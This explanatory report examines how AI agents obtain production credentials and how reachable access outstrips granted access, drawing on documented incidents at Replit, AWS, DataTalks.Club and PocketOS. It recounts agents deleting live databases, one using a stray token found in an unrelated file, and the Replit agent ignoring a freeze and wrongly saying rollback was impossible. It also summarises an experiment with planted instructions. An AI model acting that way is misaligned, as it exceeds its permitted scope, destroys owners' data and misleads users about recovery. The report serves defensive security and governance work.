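# AI agents with privileged access to production infrastructure and cloud accounts

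## What does it mean for an AI agent to hold privileges over production systems?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or calling a tool, and the software carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses its next action. Companies and individual developers use agents to write code, test it and maintain the systems it runs on, and some give their agents passwords and keys to live databases and cloud accounts. An agent with this access can repair a fault overnight, unattended, but it can also delete a customer database in seconds, as agents did in several documented cases in 2025 and 2026.

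*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) divides an agent into the model, the tools it can call, the environment where those tools run, and the authority available to it. Authority is separable from the other three. If an owner swaps in a better model but keeps the same credentials, the agent will probably behave differently, but it will still be able to destroy everything it could before.

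Most engineering teams run more than one copy of their software. Production is the live copy, including the systems and data that customers or users depend on. Staging is a test copy that is meant to be safe to change or break. A credential is anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, a key or a temporary session. Staging and production are only as separate as their credentials. If an agent working in staging can reach a production key, it can act in both.

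### Data and infrastructure

Someone can erase a database's contents by logging in and deleting the records, or by asking the cloud provider to remove the database itself and the storage underneath it.

Engineers describe this difference with two terms borrowed from networking. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines the data plane as the part of a service that does its ordinary work, such as reading from a disk or storing a file. The control plane is where customers create, describe, change and delete the servers, disks, databases and networks they rent.

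Permissions on the data plane and the control plane are separate. A person with a read-only database login can read every customer record but can't delete any. If a cloud identity's only permission is to delete databases, it can destroy all of those records without being able to read them.

A single call can delete a database on AWS's managed database service. According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, the call also deletes automated backups unless the caller asks to keep them, and nobody can cancel the deletion once it has begun. Manual snapshots survive. By default, the service takes a final snapshot before deleting the database, but a parameter in the same call skips that step.

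AWS puts obstacles in the way of deleting a database, but they are better suited to people than to programs. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, a user of the web console has to type "delete me" into a box, while a user of the command line can delete the database with a single command and no such step. Deletion protection is on by default for databases created through the console, but a caller with permission to modify the database can turn it off and then delete the database. AWS advises anyone who deletes a database by mistake to contact its support staff immediately, because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days.

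### Identities, roles and policies

Every large cloud provider checks each of these calls in much the same way. AWS's *How IAM works* describes Amazon's version. A person or program presents a credential, and the provider matches it to an identity that the account trusts, then gathers the policies that apply to that identity. A policy is a document that allows or refuses particular actions on particular resources. For example, it might let an identity restart the web servers but forbid it to delete them. The provider refuses requests by default, so policies must allow every part of a request before it goes through. An explicit refusal in any policy overrides an allowance in any other.

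Cloud permissions are often grouped into a named role. A person, program or agent that takes on the role gets temporary credentials for it. The older alternative is a long-term access key, which works until someone withdraws it. In either case, the system checks the identity attached to the credential, not who or what is using it, so it treats an agent that presents an engineer's credential as the engineer.

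Many services use tokens instead. A token is a string that gives whoever presents it a set of permissions, and its scope is the list of resources and actions that it covers. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for the common kind, says that "any party in possession" of such a token can use it. The service doesn't check who the holder is or how they got it. If someone pastes a token into a text file, every person and agent that can read the file can therefore use the token's permissions.

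*Privileged access* here means the ability to change or delete production data, alter infrastructure, deploy code, or change other identities' permissions. The definition excludes read-only access because reading customer records, though it can seriously harm confidentiality, doesn't change the systems. The distinction is imperfect, since an agent with read-only access may find a credential that gives it privileged access.

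How long an agent holds permissions matters, as well as what they allow. *Standing access* means permissions that remain in force between tasks. An owner can instead grant permissions for one task and withdraw them afterwards, so that an agent that later goes wrong no longer has them.

The usual standard for both is least privilege, the principle that an identity should have only what its task requires. The definition in *least privilege*, from the US standards agency NIST, covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", so it applies to AI agents even though it predates them. Organisations rarely meet the standard. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, and a count of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting service GitHub, 99.8% of which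 had more permissions than they needed. Both figures describe the cloud accounts and workflows that agents are now joining, not the agents themselves.

### Files, pipelines and protocols

An agent need not call a cloud provider directly in order to change production. Three other routes are common enough to need a description.

Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing servers, networks and databases in text files, which a tool then uses to build them. Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is a widely used tool of this kind. As HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* explains, the files state the desired end result; Terraform compares them with its record of what exists, previews the changes and then makes them through the cloud provider's interfaces. HashiCorp warns that removing a database's block from the file and applying the change destroys the actual database.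 Terraform also has a command that removes everything a configuration manages, and HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* notes that people will typically not want to use it on long-lived objects in production. An agent that can edit the files and run Terraform can do whatever Terraform's credentials allow.

A deployment pipeline is the series of automated steps that tests new code and puts it into production. The pipeline needs production credentials, and it runs when a person or program submits a change. Even an agent in a sealed container with no production credentials can run a script with the pipeline's permissions if it can write the script and trigger the pipeline. Goel describes this as privilege amplification. An inventory of the agent's own credentials would not reveal this access.

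The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. For example, a database company can publish an MCP server, a small program that offers actions such as "list tables" or "run query", and any agent that supports the standard can call them. The tool rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) are for tools that the model itself discovers and invokes, and they recommend keeping a human in the loop. The standard does not supply the permissions. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the standard's authorization scheme is optional, and a server that communicates with the agent's software through local input and output should take its credentials from its environment. An agent connected to such a server can take any action the server offers that the server's credentials allow.

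### Granted, reachable and used access

An agent's "access" can mean three things, which can differ greatly. *Granted access* is the permissions someone deliberately assigned to the agent. *Reachable access* is everything the agent could do with the credentials its owner gave it, those it inherits from the environment it runs in, and those it can find. *Used access* is the permissions the agent exercised in a stated period.

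Reachable access is close to what Parkinson and colleagues call effective authority, which is every pair of an operation and a resource where the agent can perform that operation on that resource at a given moment, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. All three quantities can be counted in these pairs and compared on one scale. The same paper shows how easily they differ in ordinary use. A coding assistant asked to summarize the open issues in one GitHub repository needs two read-only tools on that repository. If the user has connected it with a classic token that covers repositories in general, the assistant has about 40 tools, including 16 that make changes, and they work on every repository the user can access.

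In a hypothetical case, a small firm owns 12 domain names and 5 storage volumes. A developer tells an agent to correct the settings of one domain name and gives it a token from an earlier clean-up job, knowing that the token lets its holder edit any of the domains and delete any of the volumes. A colleague once left a key to the production database in a project file that the agent can read. Anyone with that key can read, change and delete the database's records. The agent edits the one domain name and stops.

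| Quantity | What it contains | Operation–resource pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | Edit any of 12 domain names; delete any of 5 volumes | 17 |
| Reachable | The same 17, plus read, change and delete records in the production database | 20 |
| Used (that day) | Edit one domain name | 1 |

The task needed one pair, so least privilege failed by 16 before anyone considers the stray key. Someone who examined only the activity log would find an agent that edited a domain name, and might conclude that it had very little access. Someone who examined only the token's settings would find 17 permissions and miss the database, which is probably the firm's most valuable possession. (The count is also blind to stakes: it gives one domain name the same weight as the whole customer database.)

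The quantities do not always nest. Suppose the developer had thought the token covered only domain names, but the provider gave every token permission to delete storage. Nobody would have assigned that permission deliberately, so it would count as reachable access but not granted access. Or suppose a company-wide policy blocked all storage deletion. The token's settings would still list 17 permissions, but only 12 would work. An agent can also use access that nobody granted. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, an agent working in staging at the software company PocketOS found a token made for managing custom domains and used it to delete a storage volume.

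Reachable access is the hardest of the three to determine because it depends on the agent's environment as well as on what the agent holds. It can also grow while the agent works. An agent that can change identities' permissions may be able to give itself new ones, in which case a fixed list of what it can do understates its reach. This is why control over permissions counts as privileged access even when it includes no access to data.

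### Why an instruction is not a permission

If the developer in the example had added "do not delete anything" to the prompt, every number in the table would be the same.

According to AWS, a request to its systems contains the action, the resource, the identity making the request, some data about the resource, and connection details such as the network address and the time. Its sample request to delete a database includes the names of the action and the database, an instruction to skip the final snapshot, and a signature made with the caller's key. There is no field for what the owner told the agent. A deletion the owner forbade can therefore arrive as the same request as one the owner ordered, and the same policy will allow both. Similarly, according to the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2025), requests made with a stolen token "appear legitimate" to the server that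 receives them.

A prompt affects how likely an agent is to send a request, which can help a good deal in practice, but it doesn't change the agent's access. For a prohibition to hold however the agent behaves, the owner has to put it where the system checks permissions. Cloud policies can express quite specific rules, including rules that take effect after a certain date, so the owner can write "no deletions from Friday" as an explicit denial in a policy as easily as in a prompt. With the policy in place, deletion calls from Friday onward will fail even if the agent sends them.

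The software that runs the agent is a layer between the prompt and the provider. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, this software enforces the permission rules rather than the model, while instructions in a prompt shape only what the model tries to do. The rules are real controls because the software can block a command before it leaves the developer's machine. However, a guide from the University of Vermont points out that Claude Code can read a file through its built-in reading tool or through a shell command, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. In the invented example, a rule that stopped the reading tool from opening the file with the database key might not stop a shell command from printing that file to the screen.

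Tool labels in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are an even weaker safeguard. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and the agent's software may use the label to decide whether to ask a person for confirmation. MCP's maintainers (2026) call these labels hints and say that they "aren't enforcement", because a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it. For a guarantee, they recommend the authorization layer, network controls or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can touch.

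## How do agents come to hold production credentials?

Agents get production credentials in six main ways. An agent can inherit a developer's login, find a key in a file, connect to a service through MCP, act through a deployment pipeline, receive its own role from a cloud vendor, or manage a database it created on an app-building platform. In only some of these cases did a person decide that the agent should have access. The name that appears in the logs also differs, which affects later attempts to count what agents did.

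### Inherited logins and stray keys

Developers who manage cloud resources from a terminal usually stay logged in for a while, and a coding agent running in the same terminal can use their session. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak, who write for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, treat this as normal for agents on a developer's machine. They say these agents often run near credentials and "have access to production systems".

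An agent can get this access without anyone deciding that it should, because the company decided what the developer could do and the developer started the agent. The provider's logs will show the developer's identity, so a colleague investigating a deletion may be unable to tell whether the developer or the agent issued the command.

Some tools are designed to let agents use a developer's credentials. AWS re:Post's *Call AWS DevOps Agent from Kiro and Claude Code over MCP*, for example, describes a helper program that connects coding agents to an AWS service and signs their requests with the developer's local credentials.

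Developers can limit the access an agent inherits from their terminal by giving the terminal a weaker login. Classmethod's *Safe AWS operations with AI* sets up two AWS roles for a terminal agent, one read-only and one with broad power to make changes, and the developer switches to the stronger role when a task needs it. But the machine's base identity can take on either role, so the limit holds only if the agent can't run the switching command on its own.

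A stray key can give an agent more access than the developer's current login. Whoever created the key chose its scope for another purpose, perhaps long before anyone deployed the agent. The service will attribute the agent's requests to that key and its owner.

The agent at PocketOS used a token of this kind. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the hosting company whose systems carried out the deletion. Railway's interface accepted the request as it would have accepted one from a deployment pipeline. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace (a team's shared area) or one project, and this token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that a narrower choice existed but that "the path of least resistance" led to the broad one. The customer formally chose the level of access, but the design of a web form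 heavily influenced that choice.

A narrower token would have limited the agent to fewer projects without restricting what it could do within them. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a thread on Railway's forum, a user asks for a read-only token for an agent and learns that Railway doesn't have one. The answer suggests using Railway's MCP server and giving the agent written instructions to ask before changing production.

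### Consent through MCP

Users who connect an agent through MCP at least do so deliberately. Railway runs an MCP server that lets agents create projects, deploy software, read configuration values and manage databases. By default, Railway's command-line program passes on the user's existing login. Users can instead connect through OAuth, the standard for issuing tokens, and choose which workspaces and projects the agent's software may reach.

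Railway's earlier default, described in an announcement by the company's De Arkland, was a consent page that opened in the browser on first use, with no command-line login. Both methods connect to the same server and tools, but the present default is much like an inherited login. It is convenient and keeps long-lived tokens out of the editor's settings, but it skips the step at which a user would have limited the agent's access.

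When an application connects to Railway through OAuth, it requests a level of access, such as viewer, member or administrator, and the user picks the workspaces or projects where it applies, according to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*. The token never exceeds the user's own role, so an application that requests administrator access from a member gets only member access. Applications can request read-only access through the viewer scope, although Railway's ordinary tokens have no read-only version.

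Two features of Railway's process weaken the user's consent. Railway may skip the consent page if the user has already approved the same application with the same or broader scopes. An application can also request a refresh token, which lets it replace its short-lived access tokens without involving the user. An agent whose software holds a refresh token keeps its access until somebody revokes it.

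Railway's server offers a fixed set of tools, which makes it safer than a raw token because an agent can't use it to do anything that isn't on the list. But the current list includes tools that delete a database's backups, restore an old backup, drop an index, reset a password, and commit pending changes to a live deployment, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. Railway advises users to use the server only in non-critical environments where possible.

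The server refuses project tokens because it needs a user's identity for billing and audit trails. The records therefore name a person, which helps accountability. But to distinguish the person's actions from the agent's, an investigator would also need the records to show which connection each request came through.

### Deployment pipelines

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on code in GitHub's environment and proposes changes for people to review. It isn't meant to access production, but the code it writes may pass through a pipeline that has production access.

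GitHub lets only people with write access to the repository assign work to the agent. The agent can push code to only one branch, a separate line of changes. Neither the agent nor the person who asked for the work can approve the proposed changes, and the agent can't merge them into the main code. By default, GitHub's automated workflows don't run on the agent's changes until someone with write access has reviewed the changes and clicked a button.

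A repository administrator can switch that last requirement off. GitHub warns that doing so may let unreviewed code written by the agent gain write access to the repository or reach the secrets that workflows use. An administrator who changes the setting to save colleagues from clicking a button could therefore give the agent whatever access the pipeline has, without anyone issuing a new credential.

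The agent's own token is only part of its access. According to GitHub's *Build guardrails*, the company-wide policy on workflow tokens governs the token used in the steps that prepare the agent's environment, but not the token the agent receives for its sessions.

GitHub and the cloud provider also attribute an agent's work to different identities. On GitHub, Copilot appears as the author of its commits (saved sets of changes), with the person who assigned the task as co-author, and each commit links to a log of the session. If the agent runs on a schedule or in response to events, GitHub attributes its work to whoever set up the automation. But when the code later runs in a pipeline and changes a database, the cloud provider's logs record the change under the pipeline's role. An investigator who starts from those logs has to trace the change back through the pipeline to the commit to find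 that an agent was involved.

### An experiment on inherited permissions

Goel uses the term *ambient authority* for permissions that a program has simply because of where it runs. Examples are a key in an environment variable (a named value available to every program in a session) and a container's access to a company's internal network. He distinguishes this from a capability–intent mismatch, where the owner gives an agent a more powerful tool than its job needs. The owner can fix a mismatch by taking the tool away, but ambient authority has to be fixed in the environment, because even a useful tool picks up whatever credentials are there. Pipelines also amplify an agent's privileges, and an agent that triggers several pipelines in sequence may bypass the approvals that would normally precede a deployment.

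To see how readily these problems appear, Goel built a small agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools, for reading files, writing files, running commands, making web requests and starting a pipeline. He ran it through four scenarios, ten times each without a safeguard and ten times with one, for 80 runs in all. He counted a run as unsafe if the agent exceeded the intended scope of its task, for example by using a privileged tool it didn't need or by accessing a secret.

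| Scenario | Safeguard | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it | Tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task needs only file access, but the agent can run commands | Shorter list of tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 and 6 |
| Project files contain planted instructions | Filter on file contents | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Environment variables hold secrets | Secrets removed from the environment | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 and 10 |
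| Pipeline scripts expose secrets | Policy check | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 and 10 |

Removing the secrets delayed the agent by only about 23 seconds in Goel's measurements, and the agent still finished every task. Filtering the text that the model read was much less effective and added more than 3,200 seconds, mostly because the agent kept retrying. An agent can't leak a key it doesn't have, so removal doesn't depend on recognising every bad instruction among many legitimate ones, as filtering does.

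Goel acknowledges that these figures aren't estimates of how often the problems occur at real companies. He designed the scenarios to bring the problems out, which partly explains results of ten unsafe runs out of ten. Ten safe runs also don't show that a safeguard is reliable, because one that failed a quarter of the time would still produce ten safe runs in a row about 6% of the time. A bigger limitation is that the agent completed its tasks without the secrets, so it can't have needed them. An agent that repairs a production database does need a production credential, so nobody can remove that credential from its environment.

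### Roles made for the agent

Cloud vendors now sell operations agents that investigate faults in live systems, and some can also fix them. An administrator usually gives each agent its own identity, so the logs show whether the agent or a staff member took an action.

When a customer activates AWS DevOps Agent through AWS's support service, AWS creates a read-only role for investigating faults, which only the agent service can assume. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) reports that on 25 August 2026 AWS added the ability for the agent to make changes. This feature is off until an administrator registers a second role for it and enables it in the settings.

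AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), the ready-made policy for the second role, allows every action on every resource except in nine families of services, most of which manage identities, credentials and accounts. Read on its own, the policy appears to let the agent delete any database in the account.

Takayama, who also quotes AWS's guide to the feature, found much tighter limits in practice. A person must approve each change. AWS then issues a temporary credential that covers only the approved operation, and only if the operation is on a list that AWS maintains. The service also refuses some requests even if the policy and the approver allow them, including requests to delete resources or change the boundaries on its own permissions. Takayama created two faults and asked the agent to repair them. The role's policy permitted the agent to add a missing firewall rule, but it couldn't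 do so because the action wasn't on AWS's list. It did restore a missing network route after he approved the change.

The customer controls the role's policy, while AWS controls the list and the refusals. A customer who doesn't want to depend on AWS's choices can write a narrower policy, and anything outside that policy will fail even with approval.

Microsoft's equivalent for its Azure cloud is Azure SRE Agent. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, each agent gets its own identity, which has no permissions until an administrator assigns it groups of resources. The administrator also picks a permission level. Microsoft's *Manage permissions* lists Reader as the default and Privileged as the alternative, which lets the agent change resources of the types it finds in those groups. The name "Reader" is slightly misleading, because the standard set-up also lets the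 agent close alerts and change monitoring settings across a whole subscription. With enough permissions, the agent can run any command that a person could run through Azure's command-line tool, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*.

If the agent lacks a permission, it can ask to borrow an administrator's. The administrator clicks a button to approve, and the agent repeats the command with that person's credentials. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, the agent reuses the borrowed token for every operation in a longer investigation. One click can therefore cover many changes, whereas AWS asks for approval of each one. The result message includes the name of the person who lent the permissions.

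Giving an agent its own identity doesn't settle who was responsible for a change. In an example from Microsoft's *User roles*, an engineer asks for a fix, a manager approves it, and the agent carries it out under its own identity. The engineer might not have been allowed to make the change alone. Goel raises the same concern about company-wide agents, since employees can use an agent's permissions to reach things their own permissions would not allow. In Microsoft's example, the manager's approval is the safeguard, and a log that recorded only the agent's identity would leave out both people.

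### Agents that manage what they build

On an app-building platform, a user describes an application and the platform's agent creates it, including its database. The agent has access to both because it created them. The user may never have thought about database permissions.

Railway is a hosting company, not strictly an app builder, but its agent does similar work from the dashboard. It manages services, investigates failed deployments and proposes code changes. Abdelwahab writes that the agent holds all destructive operations for the user to review before they take effect. In the command-line version, the agent asks the user to allow or deny actions that need approval.

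Reviewing destructive operations helps only when they look destructive. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a Railway customer, denseflux, describes asking the agent to install a tool alongside a live application. By this account, the agent created a new database for the tool but entered the production database's details in the tool's settings, and the tool overwrote the production data. Nobody has independently confirmed the story. If it is accurate, the agent made an ordinary configuration change and never issued a delete command. Railway treated the agent's action as the customer's and declined, in an automated reply, to restore the data because it doesn't do so for "user-initiated actions like this".

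These routes can also be combined. Railway's MCP server includes a tool that passes plain-language requests to Railway's own agent, so a coding agent on a developer's laptop can delegate tasks to that agent. The coding agent's tool list shows only one entry for this, but that entry gives it indirect access to all of the Railway agent's tools.

### Approval settings

Most agent software lets the user decide when the agent must stop and ask. The user can have it ask every time or never ask. Between those extremes, the user can set a list of permitted commands or have a second model judge each action.

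Asking every time is the strictest, and the AWS agent works this way for all changes. Azure SRE Agent has a Review mode that asks before infrastructure changes and an Autonomous mode that doesn't. Microsoft's *Run modes* gives Review as the default for the agent as a whole, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks start in Autonomous unless the person who creates them chooses otherwise. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents on the same page, so an administrator who accepts the default for an incident plan ends up with the opposite of the recommended setting. (At the Reader level, the agent would still have to ask for permission to make most changes.)

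The user can list what the agent may do without asking. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent takes allow and deny rules for its tools. Dev Leader's *The GitHub Copilot CLI Permission Model* (2026) gives an example that allows reading but denies writing files and running commands. It cautions that these rules don't make tools connected through MCP read-only, so a user could block every local command and still leave the agent able to change a live database through an MCP server. Lists can also conflict with other settings. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* says that in Azure SRE Agent, an administrator's custom script can override even a global denial, though the system logs each override.

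Cursor uses a second model, a small classifier, to review actions that neither a list nor a sandbox has already dealt with. It compares each action with what the user asked for, then allows or blocks it. It can open files first, since a command to run a script reveals little about what the script does. When it blocks an action, it sends an explanation to the agent, which often finds a safer way to proceed without involving the user. Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. Some corporate customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. Cursor has made the classifier the default for new users.

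The team argues for the classifier on the grounds that constant prompts make people careless, so someone who has approved fifty harmless commands may not read the next one. This is plausible, and it suggests that asking every time isn't always safest. But the percentages measure how often the classifier interferes with work, and the post gives no rate for harmful actions that it lets through. During testing, the team also looked for cases where the classifier gave different answers to the same action on repeated runs, and adjusted its instructions to reduce them, which is tuning that a cloud policy doesn't need.

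At the permissive end, JetBrains' *AI Tools* describes settings in the company's database software that let agents read or modify data in all databases without confirmation.

In most of these products, the approval setting, like a prompt, changes how likely an action is but not what the agent's credential permits. Suppose an agent proposes deleting a database once in 10,000 tasks, and a company gives it 1,000 tasks a day. Without approvals, the company loses a database about every ten days. If reviewers catch nine out of ten of these proposals, it loses one about every hundred days, though each loss is just as large. If the reviewers grow tired and approve everything, the company goes back to losing one about every ten days, even though nobody has changed a permission.

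AWS DevOps Agent is an exception, because it receives a credential to make a change only when someone approves the change, and the credential covers only that operation. Azure SRE Agent also gains access when it borrows an administrator's permissions, which are added to its own for the length of a task. When Cursor or a Copilot agent runs on a laptop, the developer's login is available to the agent before the approval prompt appears and remains available if the developer clicks "no".

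## What access did agents hold when they deleted production data?

Between July 2025 and July 2026, agents destroyed live systems or their data in at least five incidents reported in enough detail to work out what access the agents had. Other incidents have been reported in less detail. The agents got their access from a platform's default setup, an engineer's permissions, a developer's login, a stray token, and a database connection the owner supplied on purpose. Most of the detail comes from people who lost data and companies defending their products, so the source of each claim matters.

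### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025 he was using Replit, an app-building platform, to make an application for its members. By SaaStr's account, he had spent more than 100 hours on it over nine days and had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. Replit's agent received eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze.

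The agent could still change the live database because Replit gave each app only one. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the same database served for preview, testing and production. An agent building an app has to create and alter tables, and on Replit those tables held the real records. Lemkin hadn't known that development and production shared a database. He never gave the agent a production password, and there was no separate one he could have withheld.

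After some queries came back empty, the agent wiped the data by running a command that TechIssuesToday identifies as "npm run db:push". Scripts with that name usually update a database's structure to match the description in an app's code. Madden (2026), who writes for Prisma, the maker of one such command, warns in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that these commands delete any data that no longer fits the new structure. If TechIssuesToday is right, a reviewer looking for the word "delete" wouldn't have seen it in the command.

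The app lost 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function couldn't restore them, and he believed it at first. Fortune reports that he recovered the data himself, and The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the company had backups and a one-click restore. According to TechTarget, Masad also said that the agent lacked access to the proper internal documentation, which could explain the false answer without any intent to deceive. heise online reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work and was to receive compensation.

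Replit didn't contest the main facts, and Masad said that such a deletion should never be possible. The Stack criticized Lemkin for not publishing his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and said "production" was a grand word for a quickly built pet project. Those are fair doubts about how much the loss mattered and what led up to it, but they don't change what access the agent had, which Replit conceded when it began to separate the databases.

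A separate production database would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had ignored every instruction. Lemkin had ordered the freeze only in the chat, and SaaStr complains that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read a copy of the production database but can't change it.

The agent can still change the production database indirectly. When the user publishes the app, Replit applies the agent's changes to the development database's structure to production, and these can include deleted columns and tables. Replit flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user to approve it. Some apps also continued to share a database with each other until 8 June 2026, when Replit shut down these shared databases. Copying an app used to copy the address of its database, so both apps wrote to the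 same records.

### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused an outage at AWS. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's story, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that in mid-December engineers let Kiro make certain changes to a system that customers use. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

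Deleting a test environment and rebuilding it from scratch is a normal repair because downtime there doesn't matter, but doing the same to a live system causes an outage that lasts until the replacement is running.

The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave them the same permissions. Kiro therefore inherited the engineer's access, much as an agent in a developer's terminal does. The engineer also didn't need a colleague's approval, which AWS would normally have required. Amazon agrees that the access was too wide. It told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and in its rebuttal it blamed a misconfigured role. Neither account lists what the role allowed, so an outsider can't tell whether a correctly configured role would have let Kiro do its job without being able to delete the environment.

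Amazon told The Decoder that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless the user changes the setting. The engineer must therefore have either approved the plan or relaxed the setting beforehand. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests but doesn't prove that the setting had been relaxed.

Amazon said the outage affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. GeekWire places the region in mainland China. Amazon also said the outage didn't affect storage or databases, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. Neither side mentions lost data, so this case involves only deleted infrastructure.

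The factual dispute is over whether a second event affected AWS. Several employees told the Financial Times about another disruption, this one involving Amazon Q Developer, also one of the company's AI tools. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its rebuttal, Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

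AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder thinks this fits badly with the claim that user error was the whole problem. Amazon responds that it tries to learn from every incident, however small, and peer review does catch human mistakes too. But a second reviewer guards against bad decisions as well as wrong permissions, so the new requirement covers more than the error Amazon blamed.

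### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. He described what followed in his alexeyondata newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and later in the Rootly interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

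Grigorev already managed the course platform with Terraform and decided to add the new site to the same project so both could use one private network. The agent advised him to keep them separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Terraform tracks existing resources in a state file and doesn't detect resources missing from it. Grigorev believed he kept the file in cloud storage, but it was on the laptop he had just replaced. On the new laptop the record was empty, so Terraform began building the whole platform again. Grigorev expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission requests, and by the time he stopped the agent, Terraform had created some of the resources.

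Grigorev then asked the agent to find and delete the duplicates. According to his interview with Rootly, he told it to leave production alone and to show him the list first. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder from his old laptop and pointed the agent to the archive for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, and he didn't notice that the old state file had replaced the new one. When the agent proposed "terraform destroy" as a simpler way to finish the clean-up, he let it go ahead.

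| Moment | What the state file listed | Effect of the command |
|---|---|---|
| First run on the new laptop | Nothing | "Apply" began to duplicate the platform |
| After Grigorev stopped it | The duplicates | "Destroy" would have removed only the duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | The live platform | "Destroy" removed the live platform |

The agent's permissions were the same in all three rows. An audit of them that evening would have shown that the agent could delete the platform, but not that a routine clean-up command would now delete it.

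Grigorev doesn't name the credential in either of his accounts of the incident. The agent ran Terraform and AWS's command-line program on his laptop, so it presumably used his AWS login. It deleted the database, the private network, the application servers and the load balancers, so the login must have had permission to remove all of them. Grigorev also kept development and production in a single Terraform project, so one command could remove both.

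A permission prompt might not have saved the platform, because Grigorev saw the agent's proposal, found it logical and would probably have approved it. Reading the list of what Terraform was about to destroy would have helped, because the live database would have been on it. With deletion protection on, AWS would have refused to delete the database until someone switched the protection off.

Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a backup every night. But deleting the database had also deleted the automated backups. AWS warns of this in its documentation, but Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, hadn't known it. He paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and got a reply in 40 minutes. AWS had kept a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. It restored the snapshot 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in the table of students'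 answers alone. The agent's access had covered every automated backup in Grigorev's account, but not the copy that AWS held.

Nobody disputes the facts, and Grigorev calls the incident his own fault. He told Rootly that he doesn't blame Claude, though he also said he would never have unpacked the production record into the working folder and then run the command himself. After the incident, he revoked the agent's permission to run commands and began reviewing every Terraform plan by hand. He also exports backups to storage that Terraform doesn't control. He moved the new site to its own Terraform project but kept a single AWS account, because separate accounts seemed like too much work for one person.

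### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the Cursor editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database with one request to Railway, which hosted it. The founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing routine work in staging when it came across a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. This required a Railway token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task.

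This was the account-wide token that Crane had created for managing custom domains. The deletion took nine seconds.

Some press accounts differ from Crane's post on what the agent was asked to do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS gave the agent access to Railway for an infrastructure clean-up and that the agent misread an order to remove unused resources. According to Crane's post, nobody asked for a deletion of any kind or gave the agent the token.

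Crane and Railway also disagree about whether customers can limit a token's access, and each is partly right. Crane wrote that customers can't restrict Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root", meaning it has full access. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that customers can limit a project token to a single environment, but that restricts only where the token works. Custom domains usually belong to the live application, so a token for managing them would probably have to work in production, where it could still have deleted the volume. Railway's narrower tokens might therefore not have prevented the deletion. A token restricted to domain operations would have, but Railway didn't offer one.

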